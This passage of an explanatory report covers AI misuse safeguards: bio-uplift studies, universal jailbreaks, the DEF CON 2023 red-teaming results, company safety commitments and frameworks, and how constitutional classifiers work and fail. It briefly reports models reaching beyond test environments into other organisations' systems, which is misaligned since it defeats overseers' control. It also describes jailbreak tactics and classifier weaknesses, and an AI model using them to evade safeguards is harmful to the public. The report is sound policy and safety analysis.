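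Some of the participants' problems came from model errors rather than poor lab technique. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though newer models may do so less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Those who worry about biological misuse have several replies. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, but even participants with only internet access did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might matter less than many experts believe. But the tasks were fairly basic, and more than nine in ten participants failed in Hong and colleagues' much larger trial. Anthropic also argues that cheaper DNA and standardised laboratory kits have made the physical work easier. Soice and colleagues worried that a person without the skills might pay an unwitting laboratory to do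 the work, so they wanted such laboratories to screen customers' samples as well.

The other reply to the sceptics is that a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack might justify a lot of effort. Anthropic puts the risk firmly among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledges that its staff disagree about how big it is. The sceptics seem to be right about novices using the models of 2025, but those models are now well out of date. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than another written test.

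### Why developers aim at universal jailbreaks

The feared scenario determines what a safeguard has to do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an attacker with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Making a weapon would require many difficult steps, any of which could go wrong. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would help such an attacker mainly by assisting repeatedly over a long period, rather than by revealing one secret.

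Anthropic therefore tries to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than stop every leak. As an example of a leak it does not target, it gives the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, which is easy to find elsewhere. In a shorter statement, Anthropic says the new measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. The new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

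This target is much easier to defend. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 questions, and that each attempt carries a 1% chance that the developer will notice and ban him. With a universal jailbreak that always works first time, he makes 100 attempts, and his chance of finishing before a ban is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If he instead has to try ten different approaches for each question, he makes 1,000 attempts, and his chance is

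$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%.$$

These numbers are invented, and a real attacker could open new accounts, but the example shows how a long project changes the attacker's odds. Every extra try helps an attacker who wants a single forbidden answer, but a project that needs a hundred answers brings a new risk with each one.

The scenario also changes what counts as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues had counted any on-topic answer as a success, but Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model noticeably less capable. Anthropic believes a jailbreak that substantially weakens the model is unlikely to help with a weapon, even if the model rarely refuses. Researchers testing these safeguards therefore need to check the quality of answers over many questions.

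Classifiers with a narrow target also block fewer questions from legitimate biologists, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers, and in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises wider "trusted access" for qualified defenders.

Blocking universal jailbreaks is most useful against novices. It would do less to stop a trained virologist, who might need help with only two or three steps and could get it through a few separate jailbreaks with little risk of a ban. Anthropic's later trials suggest that people with such training do gain from its models.

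## Voluntary commitments and the DEF CON red-teaming event

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would do red-teaming. President Biden's executive order that October required some developers to report their red-teaming results.

That promise had no legal force, but a company that has publicly promised red-teaming still has to organise it and be able to show that it happened. In December 2024, for example, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office about the White House commitments. It gave Amazon about four weeks to describe its progress and said it would publish a report on all the signatories. Such a letter is awkward for a company only if the promise was clear enough to break and outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it.

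### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), lists misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as areas to test.

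Some of the other commitments also relate to jailbreaks. The companies promised to share information about attempts to bypass safeguards, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments did not specify how much red-teaming a company should do, and that nobody was responsible for monitoring whether it did any. There was also little agreement about what red-teaming involved. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, told CyberScoop that August that red-teaming of language models was "super poorly defined" (*Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*).

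The July text also had a large gap because, where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. CNAS (2023) highlighted this limit in its notes on the pledge. Examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the chatbots that people were jailbreaking that summer were exempt. A company that never built anything better than GPT-4 might never have had to red-team a model. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, which added weaker developers' future models but still excluded all models already on sale.

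### The DEF CON event of August 2023

DEF CON is a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days at the August 2023 conference, 2,244 people attacked language models from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House had announced the event in May, so the July commitments can't have caused it. Still, the event is one of the clearer cases of political pressure changing what AI companies did.

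AI Village, a group of hackers who work on machine learning, had begun planning the event in 2022 and used Anthropic's red-teaming paper from that year to explain the idea. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few developers had been interested, but none were after ChatGPT came out. By then users were publishing jailbreaks every day, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff assumed the organisers were more of these users. At the end of January 2023 the organisers decided to cancel. In this case at least, the public jailbreaks at first made companies less willing to let outsiders test their models.

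The organisers attribute the companies' return to a successful trial with college students in March and support from the White House's science office, but CyberScoop reported that it took the White House's involvement to convince the companies.

Participants chose from 21 challenges, each requiring them to make a model fail in a particular way. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation to judges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. That is 15.5% of the conversations and 42% of the submissions, though the slides give the second figure as 45%, perhaps because they leave out some submissions. The table combines the slides' conversation counts with success rates from the event's transparency report, as given in The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover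 AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* (2024).

| Challenge: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe a place that does not exist | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over 50% |
| Grant administrator access to a fictional firm's network | 1,378 | over 50% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
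| Overcorrect for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The models resisted offensive requests much better than requests that merely invited a mistake, such as an 11-year-old entrant's request for detailed directions to an imaginary volcano. That fits what developers had trained them to refuse, but getting a model to make a mathematical error isn't misuse. None of the 21 challenges concerned weapons. The one closest to ordinary crime asked for instructions on secretly watching someone, and it drew 1,114 conversations, fewer than the bad maths challenge. The organisers had based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers issues such as privacy and discrimination, and they also wanted the event to be suitable for teenagers.

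Well-known tricks did badly. None of the 580 attempts to have a model ignore its previous instruction worked, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Prompts that began "You are a", a common opening for role-play, worked in 9.8% of 2,413 tries, which is below the overall rate. Participants did better by building a false claim into a question. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, according to the transparency report's key findings, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). This is a problem for anyone building safeguards, since a classifier that blocked requests for stories and role-play would mostly block harmless people.

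The 15.5% is an average across eight models, not the attack success rate of any actual product. The developers had agreed to take part only if their models were anonymous. Some models were research systems with little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection. In a hypothetical case with equal numbers of conversations per model, attacks could succeed every time against one unprotected model and only 3.4% of the time against each of the other seven, and the average would still be 15.5%.

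Grading was also partly subjective. One participant got a model to call doctors more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether that was a failure. Because participants picked their own challenges and submitted only the attempts they thought had worked, the rates in the table don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, said the organisers planned to give the developers the data "so they can improve their LLMs". The developers had some reason to want it, since Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming on that scale internally. But the published accounts of the event don't identify any safeguard that a developer built or changed because of it. The organisers released the conversations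 to researchers, and the report, whose authors' institutions included Google and Cohere, suggested using the conversations as a benchmark for refusals.

A smaller event at DEF CON in 2024 dealt with one of these problems by defining failure in advance. Participants looked for behaviour that fell outside the model's documented purpose. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports of flaws, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The target was OLMo, an open model, so the results applied less directly to the big commercial developers.

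### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red-teaming, and scored all 16 signatories on what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored everything separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

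The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming in every risk area listed in the commitments. They were also the only two that could show they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because reward schemes are of little use unless people know about them.

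A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories in 2024, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as progress on red-teaming and watermarking, with less evidence of progress on sharing information or letting outsiders report problems.

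The scores are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed anything. The researchers supplemented their manual search with an automated search for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. A company could therefore earn points for things it was already doing.

### Seoul and Washington

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The main promise was to write safety frameworks. Outsiders can check this more easily than a promise to red-team, because they can see whether a company has published a framework, though the framework may still be vague.

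On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

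The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check whom. However, the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results. A researcher who wanted to repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise could find out that a company had hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

Its concerns are also somewhat different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The signatories therefore promised to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Better resistance to jailbreaks would do little to prevent such access, since no malicious user is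 involved.

All three pledges are voluntary, so a company that ignores one risks embarrassment more than punishment. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Existing practice or new work

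In voluntary commitments, companies may promise only what they already do. OpenAI and Microsoft were red-teaming GPT-4 in 2022, and Anthropic had published its own red-teaming that year, so for them the first White House commitment mostly described existing work. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already put several of the Accord's practices in place. Wang and colleagues found that every signatory of the 2023 commitments reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

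The suspicion that the 2023 commitments only described existing practice fits the leading developers better than the rest. If it were true of all the signatories, most should have scored well, but ten of the 16 scored 53% or less. The pledge seems to have gone beyond what these companies were doing, or at least what they were willing to show. Their low scores are equally consistent with ignoring the pledge and with slowly catching up to it.

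Some evidence suggests that the pledges created work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four of the first seven signatories founded in July 2023, publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments. Anthropic keeps a public page listing what it has done to meet each of its promises. These results are modest and show more effort going into documentation than into new defences. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said the commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. Biden's order, with its reporting rule, is consistent with that view.

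The DEF CON event is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because the developers had lost interest and returned once the White House was involved. But they agreed to an anonymous test, mostly of errors and bias, and the public learned nothing from it about any company's resistance to jailbreaks.

A company could keep all its 2023 promises without making its models harder to misuse. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from the wording of the commitments, and none of the indicators concerns fixing what red-teamers find. A developer could find a universal jailbreak in testing, report it and release the model anyway. The frameworks promised at Seoul went further, because companies were supposed to use them to set the level of risk at which they would have to act.

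## Safety frameworks that make safeguards a condition of release

The three best-known safety frameworks already existed when companies promised to write such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework that December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit. METR, which evaluates AI models, later listed twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

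The Seoul promise may explain some of the later frameworks, but rivals also copied one another. OpenAI acknowledges in the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that it drew on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes this kind of copying partly to recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice.

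### From a capability test to a release decision

The frameworks all work in roughly the same way. The developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and gathers evidence that they work before deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or wait.

OpenAI describes these steps in the most detail. For biology, its tests cover the whole process of making a weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get after bypassing the safeguards. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

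A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the chatbots already on the market, every new one might add only a little and never cross the threshold.

OpenAI can release a model rated High only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which covers how someone could cause such harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.

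Before 2025, OpenAI checked its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question scores low and so appears safe, but a single good jailbreak can restore the ability that the refusals hid. OpenAI's current safety framework calls for assessing each safeguard, which for refusals means testing how well they resist jailbreaks.

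A company therefore cannot sell a finished model until its jailbreak resistance is good enough. The discovery of a universal jailbreak can delay a launch, which the White House commitments never required, and the rest of the company then has to wait for the people working on classifiers. Anthropic says in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that public safety goals create a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise and may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It counts this effect among the policy's past successes.

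The incentive is limited to very severe harms. A jailbreak that helped a fraudster write better letters would not delay a release under any of the three frameworks, although the companies have other rules against fraud. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework still includes large-scale manipulation.

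### What the three developers have to show

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two thresholds for CBRN weapons, a lower one for attacks that would do significant harm and a higher one for severe harm. The table compares the current versions of the three frameworks.

| Developer and version | Evidence about misuse safeguards | Who approves release | If a rival's safeguards are weaker |
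|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months, describing the safeguards and how well they work | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Can use this to justify going ahead, but if it plays a major role the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | A Safeguards Report | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Can lower its own safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
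| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | An assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at the higher threshold | "The appropriate governance function" | Can count this as a reason why its own release adds little risk |

None of the frameworks specifies a maximum acceptable attack success rate or how many hours safeguards must withstand expert attackers. OpenAI gives what it describes as an illustrative list of evidence that might count, such as how much effort red-teamers need for each success, how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier products, and how quickly the company patches new ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says these are fine directions but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

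Anthropic comes closest to a measurable standard. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so in principle someone could test both versions with the same attacks. Google DeepMind asks for evidence that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards, and for protection in proportion to the risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

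The people who judge the evidence mostly work for the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. Google DeepMind doesn't say in its framework who sits on the body that approves a release.

The clauses about rivals have some logic. If another company's model gives the same help with no safeguards, a sensible attacker will use that one, and a stronger classifier elsewhere prevents very little. But two companies could each cite the other as a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's version guards against this fairly well. If both companies followed it, the more protective one could relax only until its safeguards were slightly better than the other's, and the other could not relax at all. Google DeepMind's version does not include this limit.

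### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Until 2026, Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels. Models under the basic standard, ASL-2, were trained to refuse dangerous requests about CBRN weapons. ASL-3 required safeguards that made a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

In February 2025 Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the biological threshold to release it under ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was somewhat concerned that the next one might reach the threshold. After the launch, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice running them.

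That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 in May 2025 before determining whether the model needed it. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required the higher standard unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It could return to the older ASL-2 safeguards if further tests were reassuring.

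A rule like this gives developers a reason to start building safeguards well before a dangerous model exists. Classifiers take a long time to build, and a developer that waited for a conclusive test before starting would have to delay its product. In October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, Anthropic (2026) published a plan for four layers of ASL-3 safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a system for detecting and patching jailbreaks. Opus 4 launched with a version of each.

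The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be able to fix new jailbreaks quickly. Its researchers had found that a language model could write many variants of a newly discovered attack, and that a classifier trained on those variants blocked similar attacks much better. Anthropic cites this work as an important part of why it believed it could meet the requirement, with a target of days to weeks for each fix. Anthropic itself judged that its safeguards met the standard, though it acknowledged that red-teamers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified remedies.

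OpenAI reached the same point two months later, in July 2025, when it gave a High biological rating to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Under its framework, that rating made adequate misuse safeguards a condition of release. OpenAI later said that in June its models were already approaching the High threshold for biology, and that it had announced stronger safeguards, more testing and more work with outside experts that month.

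Three months before, OpenAI had written that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. Until then, it had relied on the models' limitations for safety. OpenAI had had a framework since 2023 and Anthropic for longer, but both made these decisions within a few months of each other in 2025, when their models became good enough at biology to prompt stronger safeguards. The frameworks required better safeguards as models improved, and would have required much less if the models had stopped improving.

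### Changing the rules

A company that adopts a safety framework writes the rules itself, decides whether it has followed them, and can change them. It might therefore change them when they start to cost money.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported some lapses in the first year of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some other tests. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

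On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's requirements for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. Theft matters for misuse because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may well have been, since the standard mainly concerned criminals and other attackers outside government, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the old wording would have delayed the release.

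The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if its rivals do not. It also includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments".

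Anthropic argues in its defence that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also points to new forms of openness. Besides the Risk Reports, it promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its procedures, and it shares the full reports with at least 200 employees.

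Under the rewrite, Anthropic still has a firm plan to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards it already runs against amateur misuse of biology, whatever its rivals do. The rewrite changed more at the next threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. There, the harder and more expensive safeguards became a recommendation that the industry make its models hard to jailbreak reliably, even for a well-funded team. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

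OpenAI has also had to write rules for a model it had already built. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework because an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version called for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The 2025 version anticipated an update before any model got that far, so the rewrite was not a breach in itself, but OpenAI was now setting the standard while knowing which model had to meet it.

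Both companies have begun to give outsiders more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has similar arrangements with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Outside assessors make it harder for a developer to grade itself generously, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers models that can automate AI research. Strong biological abilities alone don't require one, although the oversight trust can ask for a review at any time.

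### The release pause of November 2026

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Press coverage partly conflated this pause with a separate decision, announced in the same essay, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks for security and alignment reasons.

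In 2026 Anthropic held back models it could have sold because it considered its classifiers inadequate. This is the clearest case so far of weak misuse safeguards delaying a developer's products. The safeguards for Opus 4 had been ready, and that launch went ahead. Amodei described the 2026 delays as costly.

Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its general promise to do so, though critics of the rewritten policy could reasonably have predicted that without the promise it would find reasons to keep selling. In April it had added a line to the policy saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The published policy sets the classifiers of 2025 as a minimum, and Amodei's wording suggests that the company was applying a stricter standard to its newer models. But Anthropic itself judges what those models need. The same executives could have decided that the existing classifiers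 were good enough, and an outsider reading the policy would have had little basis for objecting.

Anthropic also had reasons beyond the risk to be seen acting carefully. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism from AI safety researchers, including a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% after Amodei's essay appeared, so the announcement didn't frighten investors. But they were reacting to the whole essay, and the rise doesn't show that they liked the release pause.

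The staffing change is harder to dismiss as publicity. Amodei said that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. He said it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. He did not attribute all these moves to the classifiers, and some of the staff will work on misalignment or theft instead.

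## How misuse classifiers work and what they cost

The classifiers that Anthropic judged inadequate in November 2026 belong to a line of work almost two years old. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which the team built as part of Anthropic's commitments under its safety framework. They had first tried an older remedy, collecting successful attacks and training the model to refuse them. In early experiments, that training did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Engineers can also retrain a separate classifier without changing the model it protects.

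### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic released it in May 2025, for help with a biological weapon. An input classifier can block the request before the model replies. If it doesn't, the model may still refuse, as it was trained to. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic also runs slower checks on stored conversations. These can be more accurate than the live classifiers, because no user is waiting for them to finish, but by the time they find a problem the user already has the answer. They can still reveal jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and give the company grounds to act against an account. If a vetted organisation abuses its exemption, for instance, Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on.

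Newly found jailbreaks then become training material for the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on machine-written variants of the older attacks reduced the attack success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false positives rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

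Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer adds, using a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for an unprotected model, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the classifiers.

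### Turning written rules into a classifier

The "constitution" in the method's name is a set of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not discuss. The version for chemical weapons forbids subjects such as buying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, but permits others such as school chemistry and common medicines.

A language model with no refusal training writes requests and answers on the subjects in both lists. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks to some of them. The researchers train the classifier on the resulting examples. Because software produces the examples, Anthropic can train a new classifier when the rules change, without collecting real conversations about weapons.

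Training on examples written from the list of harmless subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because they learned to tell harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. The researchers could then set a stricter threshold without blocking too many ordinary questions.

The output classifier has a harder job than the input classifier, because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. It therefore has to judge an answer before the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates

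$$p_k = P(\text{the full answer is harmful} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k),$$

where $t_1$ to $t_k$ are the tokens so far. The system stops the answer as soon as $p_k$ exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks and also more harmless answers.

One mistaken high score is enough to cut off a harmless reply, and the classifier has many chances to make that mistake in a long one. As training went on, the researchers therefore shifted from penalising errors in each score separately to penalising errors in the highest score so far, which determines whether the user sees the rest of the reply.

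The output classifier can also cut off an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 of the answers it cut off already contained harmful information.

### What the human and automated tests showed

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to attack the first version, a prototype. About 183 were active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed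 answers to six questions across all their reports.

One report seemed to succeed completely only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Most of the other high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so the scores may understate how well the classifiers worked. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which was too much for any company to sell it as a product.

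The researchers also estimated what partial success is worth to an attacker. They imagined a project in which every step has to work. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best red-teamer, they assumed that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance per step is then

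$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

With 50 steps, the attacker's chance of finishing is $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million. With an unguarded model it is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking more questions. If the attacker could attempt each step twice, with independent chances, the chance of success would be about 7% with the classifiers and 88% without them. The classifiers would still help a lot, but they would reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of 13 rather than tens of thousands.

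The second version was cheaper to run and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests using jailbreaks kept out of its training, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, compared with under 5% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

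Chemists would have noticed the refusals more than most people, because the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry questions and 26% of a set of very difficult ones. The refusal rate also depended on the rules. The system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when it combined the improved methods with the broader CBRN rules from the human test.

Nobody had yet shown that a classifier could be both usable and able to withstand determined attackers. Anthropic later ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. They took an average of 50 hours each, and the fastest took an estimated 33. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks scored about 69% as high on the grading lists as those from an unguarded model. Anthropic took this as a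 sign that jailbreaks make a model less useful, but it noted that participants had moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the comparison is weak.

The classifiers that protected Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust. They blocked 98.3% of the attacks recorded in the earlier human test, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. This result is much weaker evidence of protection against new attacks than against old ones.

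### Cheaper systems at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

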